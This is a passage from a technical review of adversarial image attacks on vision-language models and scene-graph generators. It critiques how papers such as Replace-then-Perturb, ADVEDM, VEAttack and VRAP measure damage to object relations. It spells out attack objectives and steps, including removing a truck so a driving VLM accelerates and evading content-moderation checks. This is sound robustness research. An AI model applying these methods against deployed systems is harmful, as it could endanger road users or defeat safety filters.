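2. The model still reports both objects correctly.
3. The model reports a relation between them that is false.

The model must also have identified the relation correctly before the attack, and one correct answer is weak evidence that it did. Song and colleagues tested language models on written descriptions of the synthetic scenes and found that two versions of Vicuna scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above". Neither version answered both questions correctly in any pair with opposite correct answers. On What'sUp, a set of controlled photographs, LLaVA-1.6 answered 88.85% of the original questions correctly but was right both before and after the objects swapped places in only 78.31% of cases.

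Research on hallucination, where models make such errors on unaltered pictures, already uses similar conditions. *ChainMPQ* (Wu, Wang and Cai, 2025) defines a relation hallucination as recognising the objects but getting their relation wrong. The benchmark R-Bench, from *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), checks that models can distinguish the objects before it tests the relation. For an attack, that check has to use the altered picture, because the alteration may stop a model from recognising the cup.

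A patch that covers the spot where the cup meets the table is a harder case than "under the table". Most people would still judge that the cup is on the table, but they would be inferring it from the rest of the picture. If the patch hides so much that people become unsure, the first condition fails and the picture isn't an adversarial example. Even if people remain sure, the attack has to be more effective than a plain grey square in the same place.

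If an attack hides a cup from the model, the model can no longer report cup-on-table or cup-beside-laptop, and Recall@K will fall as though the attack had broken two relations. The second condition rules this case out, because the error lies in detecting the cup rather than in relating it to the table. Many attacks disrupt far more than one object. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026), a paper on concealing objects from VLMs, describes earlier attacks as often destroying the meaning of the whole image. However, captions often leave out objects that the model has detected, so checking whether an attack has hidden the cup requires asking the model about it directly.

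Suppose an attack changes the caption "A man riding a horse" to "A man standing next to a horse". The caption still mentions the man and the horse, but the new relation is false, so this is a relation attack as long as people still see a rider in the image. Wu and colleagues illustrate relation hallucination with almost the same error, "riding" misread as "standing". A different predicate can still be true, however. A man riding a horse is also "on" the horse and "near" it, so an attack that produced "near" would only have made the caption vaguer. The changed caption also reveals little about how the attack worked. The model may have misread the man's posture, which is a property of one object, and then chosen a relation to fit.

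The last case is a relation the model can guess from the objects' names, such as "wearing" for a man and a hat. An attack could erase all the visual evidence for "wearing" and still fail the third condition because of this language prior. That failure would not mean the model is robust.

When the picture shows something unusual, the same language prior makes the attack look more successful. *MMRel* (2024) gives the example of a model that describes a man as driving a car when he is actually pushing it. If an attack erased the evidence of pushing, the model might fall back on "driving". The attack would then meet all three conditions, even though it had only removed true evidence. What'sUp helps because its photographs show the same objects in different arrangements, so the object names alone don't determine the answer.

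### Changing an object but keeping its relations

The reverse of a relation attack changes an object and leaves its relations alone. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) argues that attacks on VLMs should be able to do this. If an attack turns an apple into a baseball, the model should still be able to say what is below the baseball, and its answers about the rest of the picture should not change. The paper calls this property "visual reasoning".

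The baseline attack moves the encoder's single summary vector for the image towards the vector for a phrase such as "a baseball". This can make the model report a baseball, but a summary vector doesn't specify where the baseball is or what should happen to the apple. In one example, the attacker wants to replace the number 31 with a safety helmet. Under this attack, the model also reported a person's head, presumably because helmets usually appear with heads.

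Replace-then-Perturb first makes an ordinary edited picture to serve as a target. A segmentation model finds the apple from a text prompt and masks it out. An inpainting model then fills the gap with a baseball that fits the surroundings. Finally, the attacker alters the original picture, within the pixel bound, until its patch vectors resemble those of the edited picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|E(x+\delta) - E(x_{\text{target}})\big\|.$$

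Each patch vector corresponds to a position in the picture, so the target specifies a baseball where the apple was, with the same books and pencils around it. TokRA also matches vectors position by position, but its target is a different photograph, so it replaces much more of the scene.

Jang and colleagues add an improved loss, Contrastive-Adv, which also pushes the vectors away from those of the original picture, with a weight of 0.3. With this loss, they apply random rotations, flips and resizing during optimisation.

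TA-VLM, a dataset built to test the attacks, has 100 photographs and 1,001 questions. When the object changes, the answer should change for 499 of the questions and stay the same for the other 502. Five VLMs first answer the questions about both the original and the edited picture. The attack scores 1 on a question if the attacked model's answer is at least as close to the answer for the edited picture as to the answer for the original, and 0 otherwise. A majority vote then combines the five verdicts.

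The results for LLaVA-1.5 at 16/255 were as follows. The two score columns appear to cover only the questions whose answers should change. Both measure closeness, but BLEU counts shared words and BGE-M3 compares meanings. The ranks compare the three attacks, and a lower rank is better.

| Attack | Score (BLEU) | Score (BGE-M3) | Average rank, answer should change | Average rank, answer should stay |
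|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with summary vector | 0.607 | 0.431 | 1.544 | 1.354 |
| Replace-then-Perturb, standard loss | 0.625 | 0.489 | 1.495 | 1.241 |
| Replace-then-Perturb, Contrastive-Adv | 0.768 | 0.635 | 1.282 | 1.287 |

With the standard loss, the edited target gives only a small gain over the baseline. Most of the improvement comes from Contrastive-Adv. The scoring is also lenient. An answer succeeds if it is at least as close to one reference as to the other, so an answer that shares no words with either could score 1 under BLEU.

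The evidence that relations survive is even weaker. On the questions whose answers should stay the same, Jang and colleagues found nearly identical similarity scores for all three attacks, so they used ranks instead. They didn't report results for relational questions separately. Their case for preserved relations rests mainly on examples. In one, the attack replaced a man's phone, and the model then described him as concentrating on boxing gloves.

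By the conditions above, Replace-then-Perturb is a recognition attack, designed to be precise. The same method could in principle produce a relation attack if the edited picture kept the original cup but moved it under the table, and the attacker matched that picture's patch vectors instead. Jang and colleagues didn't try this.

*ADVEDM* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots and self-driving cars that act on a VLM's output. An attack that scrambles the whole picture is of little use against them, because the system notices that nothing makes sense and stops. In one example, an earlier attack made the VLM describe a road as a plate of fruit with a cat nearby, and the VLM concluded that it could make no driving decision. ADVEDM instead removes or adds one object. If $D_i$ is the part of the VLM's output about object $i$ and $D'_i$ the same part after the attack, the stated goal for a target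 object $t$ is

$$\min \; \mathrm{Sim}(D'_t, D_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(D'_i, D_i) > \tau \;\text{ for } i \neq t,$$

where Sim measures similarity of meaning and $\tau$ is a threshold. The goal treats the output as a list of separate objects and has no term for relations between them.

To remove an object, the attack finds the patches whose vectors best match the object's name. It makes those vectors resemble those of blanked-out patches and moves the summary vector away from the name. Another term keeps the remaining patches close to their original values, with each patch weighted by the attention it receives. To add an object, the attack copies features from a generated picture of that object into part of the background.

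Removal succeeded 76.8% of the time and addition 70.2% at 8/255, averaged over five VLMs on 1,000 COCO pictures. The VLMs' descriptions kept 66.7% of the objects they had originally mentioned after removal and 71.6% after addition, compared with 11% to 19% under three earlier attacks. The removal figure understates the attack's precision because the formula counts the removed object as a loss, so a perfect removal from a description of three objects would score only 67%. But the measure counts only names, so putting every remaining object in the wrong place would not lower a description's score.

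The driving examples show the difference between a false premise and faulty reasoning. In one picture, the light is green and a truck is ahead in the same lane, so the VLM outputs a decision to go straight while keeping a safe distance. With the truck removed, the output still describes a green light, but now also a clear lane, and the decision is to accelerate. Removing the truck also removed the relation "ahead of", but the reasoning that followed was sound for an empty lane. Across two sets of 100 road scenes each, removing an object produced the intended wrong decision in 74.5% and 80.8% of cases.

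The method in *ADVEDM* works by keeping the VLM's chain of thought coherent, though the paper describes this as disrupting the chain. It leaves changes to objects' locations and relations for future work. A related attack, *V-Attack* (2025), makes models mistake a chosen object for something else, such as a dog for a cat. It also fooled OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which can analyse a picture at length before answering, so extra steps don't necessarily help if they start from the wrong object.

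### Can perception and reasoning be separated?

One could object that all these distinctions assume a boundary between perception and reasoning that a VLM doesn't have. Training adjusts the network to produce the right words, and nothing forces perception to finish before reasoning starts. The results of Song and colleagues are consistent with this objection, since location information passes through the same decoder layers that process the question.

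Some errors cannot be attributed to perception or reasoning alone. *What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes cases in which a model correctly answers questions about what is in the picture and correctly solves the problem from text, but fails when it has to do both at once. After reinforcement learning, these cases made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

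The objection is strong against claims about mechanism but much weaker against the conditions for a relation attack, which refer only to a person's judgement and the model's answers. If a model names the cup and the table but wrongly says that one is under the other, that is a fact about its behaviour, however the network arrived at the answer.

Behavioural tests can also examine longer chains of steps. Jaiswal and colleagues gave five VLMs physics and geometry problems with diagrams, then replaced each diagram with a description written by a person. With the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had got wrong from the diagrams. Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7% of the physics problems it had got wrong, so a correct description was rarely enough for that model. In geometry, the five models solved between 33% and 58% of the problems they had got wrong.

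The same substitution would work on an attacked picture. Suppose a model shown the picture answers that the cup wouldn't fall without the table, but answers correctly when given the description "A cup on a table" instead. The attack probably affected the information the model extracted from the picture. If the model also answers that the cup is on the table when asked about the attacked picture, it can identify the relation and draw the right inference, but it fails to combine them. A behavioural test can identify that failure without classifying it as perception or reasoning.

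## Measuring whether relations failed or only objects

Scene graphs, captions and answers each have their own measures, but most of these don't distinguish an object the model no longer recognises from a relation it gets wrong.

### Scene graphs

If $G$ is the set of annotated triplets for an image and $T_K$ the generator's $K$ most confident ones, the formula for Recall@K is

$$\text{R@}K = \frac{|G \cap T_K|}{|G|},$$

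averaged over images, with $K$ often 20, 50 or 100. Researchers prefer recall to precision here because annotators write down only some of the true relations, and precision would penalise a generator for finding the others.

A triplet counts as correct only if the subject, predicate and object are all correct, so one wrong object label makes the whole triplet wrong. As an invented example, suppose a generator gets each of the two object labels right 90% of the time and the predicate right 80% of the time, independently. It then gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 65%, of triplets right. If an attack lowers object accuracy to 60% and leaves predicate accuracy unchanged, the generator gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 29%, of triplets right. The share of correct triplets falls by more than half, even though the attack causes no new predicate errors.

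Recall@K can also miss a relation error, because it doesn't count false triplets. If the generator can list several predicates for one pair of objects, cup-under-table can rank first while cup-on-table stays in the top 50, and Recall@50 doesn't change. A stricter version allows only one predicate per pair, so a changed predicate lowers the score.

Mean Recall@K computes recall separately for each predicate $p$ in the set $P$ and then averages:

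$$\text{mR@}K = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \text{R@}K_p.$$

Mean recall gives rare predicates the same weight as common ones. Suppose a test set has 90 triplets containing "on" and 10 containing "under", and the model finds all of them before the attack. If the attack makes it miss all the "under" triplets and no others, recall over the whole set falls from 100% to 90%, but mean recall falls to 50%. Mean recall is therefore better at detecting damage to rare relations, but it still doesn't show where the damage came from.

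Three standard tasks help with this, because they differ in what the generator gets for free:

| Task | Given | The generator predicts |
|---|---|---|
| PredCls | true boxes and object labels | predicates |
| SGCls | true boxes | object labels and predicates |
| SGDet | nothing but the picture | boxes, object labels and predicates |

Researchers can run all three tasks on the attacked images to see what failed. If the PredCls score holds steady and the SGCls score falls, the attack is damaging the object labels. If only the SGDet score falls, the generator is failing to locate the objects. If the PredCls score falls, the generator is getting predicates wrong even though it was given the correct objects.

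Neither PredCls result is conclusive, though. A steady score may reflect the language prior, since a generator given the labels "cup" and "table" can guess "on" without using the image. A lower score doesn't prove that the generator could still have recognised the objects without the labels. An attack can damage the cup's visual features, which the predicate module also uses, while the supplied label keeps this from showing as an object error. The best evidence would be a fall in the PredCls score on images where the generator still labels both objects correctly in SGCls. This also applies to VRAP, since its patch is trained on a scene-graph generator. A VLM has no direct equivalent because it doesn't take boxes and labels as separate inputs. The closest substitute is to name the objects in the prompt.

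### Captions

Most caption scores count the word sequences (n-grams) that a caption shares with captions written by people. BLEU-4 finds the fractions that match for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes their geometric mean, and penalizes short captions. SPICE instead parses captions into scene graphs and compares their objects, attributes and relations. It combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and can also score each of these three categories separately.

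The captions below are invented and share one reference, "a cup on a table beside a laptop". The SPICE columns are based on a manual parse, in which the reference contains the relations cup-on-table and cup-beside-laptop.

| Caption | Error | BLEU-4 | SPICE, overall | SPICE, objects | SPICE, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a laptop beside a cup on a table | none | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
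| a cup under a table beside a laptop | relation | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| a toaster on a table beside a laptop | object | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

BLEU-4 scores the caption with "toaster" higher than the correct caption. It also penalizes "under" more than "toaster", but only because "under" is further from the start of the sentence and so appears in more four-word sequences.

SPICE's relation score doesn't separate relation errors from object errors. It is lowest for the caption whose only mistake is an object, because each relation includes the names of both objects, so changing "cup" to "toaster" makes both relations wrong. The score also treats laptop-beside-cup and cup-beside-laptop as different, which is why the correct caption scores no higher than the one with "under". Using several reference captions per picture reduces this second problem. To use SPICE as evidence of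 a relation attack, one would at least have to show that the relation score fell while the object score didn't.

CIDEr, the usual headline score on COCO, weights each sequence by how rare it is among the reference captions for the whole image set. If $g_n(c)$ is the vector of weighted counts of $n$-word sequences in caption $c$, and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the references, then

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g_n(c) \cdot g_n(s_j)}{\|g_n(c)\|\,\|g_n(s_j)\|},$$

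averaged over $n$ from 1 to 4. The word "on" appears in captions of so many pictures that it carries little weight by itself, whereas "toaster" carries a lot. A wrong preposition therefore costs points mainly through the longer sequences around it, and CIDEr leans towards objects.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, report all of these scores for one attack. They alter the picture so that the encoder's patch vectors point in a different direction from before:

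$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big).$$

This attack needs only the vision encoder, not a question or a correct answer. With a perturbation of 4/255 on COCO, LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score fell from 115.5 to 7.1, BLEU-4 from 33.0 to 4.4 and SPICE from 22.4 to 2.9. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared in the same order (gaps allowed), fell less, from 56.6 to 30.7. Mei and colleagues take this as a sign that some structural coherence remains, but it may only reflect that most English captions share a pattern like "a … on a …". They report only the overall SPICE score, so the relation score is unknown. In their examples, the captions for attacked images mention food or a game controller that isn't there, which suggests failures of object recognition.

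### Answers

VQA accuracy compares a model's answer with answers from several people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, use the standard formula,

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\; 1\right),$$

on questions with five human answers each. A model that answers "tabletop" when everyone else wrote "table" gets zero, so an attack can lower accuracy just by changing the model's wording. The score can also move the other way. With pictures altered on LLaVA-1.5 at 5/255, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.7%, which Wang and colleagues put down to the limits of the human answers.

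An attack's success rate depends on which inputs are counted. If a model's accuracy falls 15 points, from 60% to 45%, the attack has spoiled at least a quarter of the answers that were originally right, and more if some wrong answers became right. In a test of matching pictures to captions, Mei and colleagues count every altered query whose true match is missing from the top results. Their definition includes queries that would have failed without the attack. Even a rate that covers only pictures the model originally got right can be high because the model fails to recognize objects.

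Many recent papers use another language model to judge answers, which keeps correct answers from being marked wrong because of their wording. But if the judge returns only "correct" or "incorrect", its verdict, like accuracy, doesn't show whether the model got a relation or an object wrong.

### Two papers that infer damage to reasoning

Mei and colleagues also tested their attack on visual grounding, where a system has to pick out the object that a phrase describes. On the RefCOCO validation set, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 27.1% at 2/255. Their conclusion that the attack is effective in "disrupting the spatial reasoning capabilities" is unlikely to be right, given the system they tested.

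That system is the one that Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *ReCLIP*, built around CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Given "the cat to the left of the dog", ReCLIP splits the phrase into "the cat" and "the dog". It starts from a set of boxes, isolates each one by cropping the picture or blurring everything else, and has CLIP score how well each box fits each part. This gives a probability $\pi_{\text{cat}}(i)$ that box $i$ is the cat, and $\pi_{\text{dog}}(j)$ that box $j$ is the dog. The relation comes from a fixed rule: $r(i,j)$ is 1 if the centre of box $i$ is to the left of the centre of box $j$, and 0 otherwise. ReCLIP combines them as

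$$\pi'(i) \propto \pi_{\text{cat}}(i) \sum_j r(i,j)\, \pi_{\text{dog}}(j)$$

and multiplies the result by CLIP's score for the whole phrase.

If the boxes stay the same, altering the pixels can't change $r$. The left-right rule works as it did before, and the errors come from CLIP's scores for what each box contains.

Subramanian and colleagues had already tested whether CLIP's score for a whole phrase carries spatial information. They generated scenes of coloured shapes and had six versions of CLIP choose between a true phrase, such as "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder", and the same phrase with "right" in place of "left". Accuracy was between 43% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. In a control task, the false text named an object that wasn't in the scene, and the same models scored between 90% and 96%. So CLIP had almost no spatial ability for the attack to disrupt.

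The grounding results include a comparison that supports the same reading. RefCOCO+ is a companion dataset whose creators designed it to avoid spatial relations. If the attack did particular harm to spatial reasoning, accuracy should fall further on RefCOCO. Instead, the falls were almost equal:

| Test set | Before attack | After attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, validation | 48.2% | 27.1% | 44% |
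| RefCOCO+, validation | 47.3% | 27.4% | 42% |
| RefCOCO, test A | 49.0% | 23.1% | 53% |
| RefCOCO+, test A | 50.8% | 24.6% | 52% |
| RefCOCO, test B | 53.9% | 32.1% | 40% |
| RefCOCO+, test B | 49.1% | 29.6% | 40% |

There is also direct evidence that object recognition got worse. At the same pixel bound, LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, fell from 84.5 to 47.5.

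The second paper, *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that warps a picture as if it were printed on creased cloth or paper and adjusts the brightness to match. A genetic algorithm searches for wrinkle settings that make CLIP choose the wrong class for the main object. It tries several settings, keeps the best, and varies them again, with up to 350 trials per picture. The test set has 300 COCO pictures from 30 object categories.

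Hu and colleagues then asked VLMs questions about the warped pictures and had GPT-4 mark the answers. The share of correct answers fell from 68% to 45% for LLaVA-1.5, from 64% to 40% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 45% to 14% for OpenFlamingo. They argue that the drop suggests the wrinkles interfere with reasoning as well as recognition, because "VQA requires explicit reasoning".

Hu and colleagues' VQA results don't establish that the wrinkles disrupted reasoning, because VQA also requires recognition, and the search had selected wrinkles for their ability to break recognition. The wrinkles used on LLaVA-1.5 came from attacks on a version of CLIP, where they had cut classification accuracy from 93% to 42%. A model that mistakes the main object will get many questions about it wrong, however well it reasons. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked what a dog is lying on and replies that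 the object isn't a dog. The paper doesn't separate the results by type of question, so we can't tell whether relational questions did worse than questions about objects.

Optimising the wrinkles may not have mattered much either, since most of the damage seems to come from wrinkling the picture in the first place. The paper also reports results for a version labelled "random", presumably wrinkles with settings that the search hadn't tuned. InstructBLIP's correct answers fell from 68% to 45% with the random version and to 41% with the optimised one.

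### A model judge for captions

*Mirage in the Eyes* comes closer to measuring relations, because its stated purpose is to increase false claims about objects, attributes and relationships. The attack exploits attention sinks, which are tokens, often punctuation marks or articles, that receive very high attention from all the tokens after them. In the models Wang and colleagues studied, text after a sink matched the image less well than text before it.

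At each step, the attack finds the word or punctuation mark in the model's own caption whose internal vector is most similar to the average vector of the picture and prompt. One loss makes later tokens attend to it more, and another makes its vector even more similar to that average, up to a threshold. Neither loss refers to objects or relations, so the attack does not specifically target relations.

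Wang and colleagues scored the captions by giving GPT-4 human descriptions of regions in each picture and having it judge each caption one sentence at a time. They also tested random noise of the same size as the attack, a control that many papers leave out. When LLaVA-1.5 chose the most likely token at each step, the attack at 8/255 raised the share of sentences with false content from 45.2% to 53.0%, while random noise raised it to 45.8%. The corresponding figures for Shikra were 45.7% on clean images, 56.0% under attack and 47.1% with random noise.

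The attack didn't always raise the rate more than noise did. With beam search, where the model compares several candidate continuations before choosing one, noise at 2/255 raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 58.1% to 63.4%, while the attack at the same strength raised it to only 61.4%.

These scores don't separate relation errors from object errors. The judge can return "hallucination", "correct" or "cannot judge", with a reason, and its instructions emphasise claims that something exists that the descriptions don't mention. A sentence with an invented cup and a sentence with a real cup in the wrong place get the same verdict. The hallucination rates from GPT-4 were slightly higher than those from human judges. Wang and colleagues think this is because the region descriptions are incomplete, in which case the judge may be marking some true relations as false.

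They also had people sort the false content into five types: wrong main objects, wrong numbers, wrong attributes or relationships, and two kinds of fabrication. The open models tended to fabricate, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash more often got attributes or relationships wrong. This is the paper's best evidence about relations, but it groups them with attributes, so describing a red cup as blue counts the same as describing a cup on the table as under it.

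In one example, LLaVA-1.5 first describes a man at a table with a bowl of cereal in front of him. After ten steps of the attack, the caption says he is holding the bowl. After 18 steps, it describes a woman with the bowl in front of her. The caption at step 10 looks like a relation error with both objects preserved, and the one at step 18 contains a recognition error, but the score counts both as false sentences.

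Wang and colleagues decided against using CHAIR, an older score, because it checks only whether a caption mentions objects that aren't in the picture, and covers just 80 COCO categories. That narrowness could be useful here, because CHAIR could be paired with a separate score for relations to show whether invented objects had increased too. It wouldn't show which real objects the model no longer detected.

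### Counting object-preserved relation errors

A more direct approach is to count object-preserved relation errors, where the model names both objects in the attacked picture correctly but gets their relation wrong. Among pictures that the model got right before the attack, its rate is

$$\frac{\text{pictures with both objects named and the relation wrong}}{\text{pictures with both objects named}}.$$

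In this invented example, a model correctly answers a relational question about each of 800 clean pictures. Researchers then rerun the model twice, once with an adversarial patch on each picture and once with a random patch of the same size in the same place.

| | Adversarial patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with both objects still named | 560 | 650 |
| Relation wrong in those pictures | 60 | 52 |
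| Object-preserved relation error rate | 10.7% | 8.0% |

With the adversarial patch, the model gets the relation wrong in 240 of the 800 pictures, which a paper could report as an attack success rate of 30%. But in 180 of those 240 pictures, the model no longer names both objects. The other 60 are object-preserved relation errors, or 10.7% of the 560 pictures where the model still names both objects. The rate is 8% when a random pattern covers the same area. The difference is only 2.7 percentage points and could be chance. If the two groups were separate random samples, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to 6.0 points.

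The 560 pictures are those in which the model still recognised the objects under the adversarial patch, and the 650 are those in which it still recognised them under the random patch, so the two sets aren't separate random samples. The adversarial patch probably removes pictures whose objects were already hard to recognise, such as a small or half-hidden cup. The remaining pictures would then be easier on average, and their relations might be easier too. In that case, the comparison makes the attack look weaker than it is.

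The solution is to compare only pictures in which the model still identifies the objects correctly under both patches. Suppose there are 520 of these. In another 130, the model identifies the objects correctly only under the random patch, and these pictures contain 26 of that patch's 52 relation errors. In another 40, it does so only under the adversarial patch, and these contain 4 of that patch's 60 relation errors. On the 520 shared pictures, the relation error rates are then 56/520, or 10.8%, for the adversarial patch and 26/520, or 5.0%, for the random one. Restricting the comparison to these pictures widens the gap from 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

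The gap could also have shrunk. If the 130 pictures had contained only 3 of the random patch's errors, its error rate on the shared pictures would have been 9.4% and the gap 1.3 points. The published totals would be the same in both cases, so a paper has to report results for each picture, or at least for the shared group. Results for each picture also allow a more sensitive statistical test, which compares how many pictures have a relation error only with the adversarial patch and how many only with the random patch.

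The restricted comparison covers only pictures whose objects the model still recognises under both patches. An attack might do more damage to relations between objects that the model can barely recognise, but in those pictures it is hard to tell whether the model failed on the relation or on the objects.

### Controls

The random patch should have the same size, shape and position as the adversarial one, and researchers should try several random patterns, since a single one may be unusually harmful or harmless. For faint changes spread over the whole picture, the control is random noise within the same pixel bound. Random controls are weak, though, because an optimised attack will nearly always cause more errors of every kind. A stricter control is a patch optimised only to change object labels. If it causes as many object-preserved relation errors as the relation attack, the relational part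 of the loss has not made the attack better at causing them.

Each object question should start a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence it. "Where is the cup?" implies that there is a cup, and a model that tends to agree will answer "yes" to "Is there a cup?" whether or not there is one. It's better to ask what objects are in the picture, or to mix in questions about objects that aren't there, such as a kettle. Even then, a model may name the cup and the table without having located them, so it would be useful to also ask where each object is in the picture.

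A question-only baseline measures how much the model can answer without the picture. Researchers ask the same questions with the picture removed or replaced by plain grey. If the model still gives the same answer, such as "on the table", they can't use that question to tell whether an attack has damaged the visual evidence. If a wrong answer under attack matches the model's answer without the picture, the error may come from the language prior.

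The VEAttack results show why a baseline without pictures is needed. The attack cut LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score to 7.1, but the model still had 38.4% accuracy on VQAv2, down from 74.5%. A model that can hardly describe a picture is probably getting many of those answers from the questions. Mei and colleagues found that output tokens paid less attention to the picture in VQA than in captioning (0.08 on average, compared with 0.10) and more to the instructions (0.47, compared with 0.35). That fits the explanation, but attention weights are only indirect evidence. Asking the same questions without a picture would test the explanation directly.

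Finally, people have to confirm that the relation is still visible. They should see only the altered picture and answer the same question as the model, because anyone who has seen the original already knows where the cup was. The count should exclude pictures if people disagree on the answer or no longer give the original one. Naturalness ratings can't replace this check. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate naturalness, but a wrinkle can look natural and still bend the edge of the table so much that people can't tell whether the cup is on it or behind it.

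## Patches trained on scene graphs

In April 2023, Ma and colleagues published VRAP, an adversarial patch whose loss includes a term for the relations between objects. They train the patch on a scene-graph generator, then paste it onto images given to captioning and question-answering models, without using those models' gradients. VRAP is designed to target relations, but its published results are only weak evidence that it affects how models handle them.

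### Why relations might carry an attack across tasks

An attack made for one task often fails on another. The usual loss for attacking an image classifier uses that classifier's list of labels, which a captioning model does not have. Ma and colleagues thought this limitation mattered more as systems such as Visual ChatGPT began to combine many visual tasks, some of which need inference as well as recognition.

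For recognition tasks, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, had already proposed a method that needs no labels and no task-specific loss. One of their examples is a website that reads the text in uploaded pictures and separately checks them for sexual content, so that an attacker has to get past both checks. Dispersion Reduction (DR) takes a public image classifier, picks a middle layer $k$, and alters the picture so that the layer's output values become more alike:

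$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{Std}\big(F_k(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is the layer's output for picture $x$ and Std is the standard deviation. Lu and colleagues compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until its objects are hard to make out.

They explain why it should work on any task with a simplified model, in which a score is a weighted sum of the features $a$ with weights $w$. A small step that lowers the standard deviation of $a$ changes the score by an amount proportional to

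$$-\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}.$$

A score is high when large features coincide with large weights. Their covariance is then positive, so evening out the features lowers the score. Suppose a layer has two features with values 4 and 0, and the score for "cup" equals the first. Evening them out to 2 and 2 halves that score and raises any score equal to the second feature from 0 to 2. With pixel changes limited to 16 on the 0–255 scale, DR left object detectors with 52% lower accuracy than the best rival attack did, and segmentation models with 31% lower accuracy.

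Ma and colleagues reasoned that, unlike recognition tasks, captioning and question answering both require information about how objects relate. An attack that disrupts this information should transfer between the two tasks better than an attack on recognition alone.

This is plausible, but captioning and question answering also both depend on recognising objects, so an attack on recognition already harms both. Attacking relations helps only if it adds damage that attacking objects wouldn't cause. The generator also has to get its relations from the pixels. If it guesses "on" from the labels "cup" and "table", a patch can disrupt little in the picture except the cup and the table.

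### How the patch is trained

The generator is a version of MOTIFS, a model that Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Motifs*, introduced. The version that Ma and colleagues attacked comes from Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*. It recognises 150 kinds of object and 50 predicates. In its simpler form, it scores the predicates for a pair of objects $i$ and $j$ by adding three parts,

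$$y_{ij} = W_x x_{ij} + W_v v_{ij} + z_{ij},$$

and converts the scores to probabilities. The vector $x_{ij}$ holds features of the two objects, $v_{ij}$ holds features of the region that encloses both, and $z_{ij}$ depends only on the two object labels. This last part is a language prior built into the model.

Training the patch repeats four steps:

1. Place an 80-by-80-pixel patch at a random position in a picture.
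2. Run the generator on the patched picture.
3. Compute a detection loss $L_d$, which targets the recognition of objects, and a relation loss $L_r$.
4. Adjust the pixels of the patch to lower the combined loss.

The relation loss takes the highest predicate probability for each pair of objects and adds these up. Written out, with $p_{ij}(r)$ as the probability of predicate $r$ for the pair,

$$L = L_d + 0.01\,L_r, \qquad L_r = \sum_{i \neq j} \max_r\, p_{ij}(r).$$

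Because the patch is placed randomly, it can't work by always covering one particular spot, such as the point where the cup meets the table, although it will sometimes land on an object. It is also small. It would cover 1.8% of a 600-by-600-pixel image, the size used for CAPatch, whose main patch covered about 6%.

The relation loss $L_r$ grows with the number of object pairs, so its share of the total loss varies from picture to picture even though its weight is fixed at 0.01. The cup, the table and the laptop make six ordered pairs, so the weighted relation term can't exceed 0.06. When Tang and colleagues' generator has to find the objects itself, it samples 80 regions per picture. If all of them counted as objects, they would make 6,320 ordered pairs, and the limit would be about 63. The balance between the two losses also depends on the scale of $L_d$.

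### What lowering the relation loss does

The table shows how much the pair (cup, table) adds to $L_r$ for four invented sets of probabilities, assuming the generator can output only three predicates.

| | on | beside | under | Added to $L_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Partly blurred | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Fully blurred | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
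| Confidently wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the highest can't fall below one third. With 50 predicates, the limit is 0.02. At this limit, the generator gives "on" and "under" equal probability, so it loses the original relation without predicting a false one. A confident "under" would raise the loss above its starting value, so minimizing $L_r$ discourages the kind of error that the attacks on relation labels in the next section are designed to cause.

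A false predicate can still become the most probable one by accident. If the patch could change the generator's scores freely, the slope of the highest probability would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the score of "on", −0.7 × 0.2 = −0.14 for "beside" and −0.7 × 0.1 = −0.07 for "under". A step that lowers the loss therefore lowers the score for "on" and raises the score for "beside" twice as much as the score for "under". Once "beside" overtakes "on", further steps lower the score for "beside" instead. The generator may therefore report "beside", but only with low confidence.

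This changes if "no relation" is among the labels. Zellers and colleagues include it as "background" because most pairs of objects in a picture have no annotated relation. Up to 75% of the pairs that Tang and colleagues sampled for training had none. The result then depends on whether the maximum in $L_r$ covers that label.

Suppose the maximum includes "no relation". For the pair (table, cup), where the order is reversed and no annotated relation holds, the generator might give "no relation" a probability of 0.9. Lowering the maximum shifts probability from "no relation" to "on", "under" and the other relations. Since most pairs have no annotated relation, much of the loss would train the patch to add relations to the scene graph.

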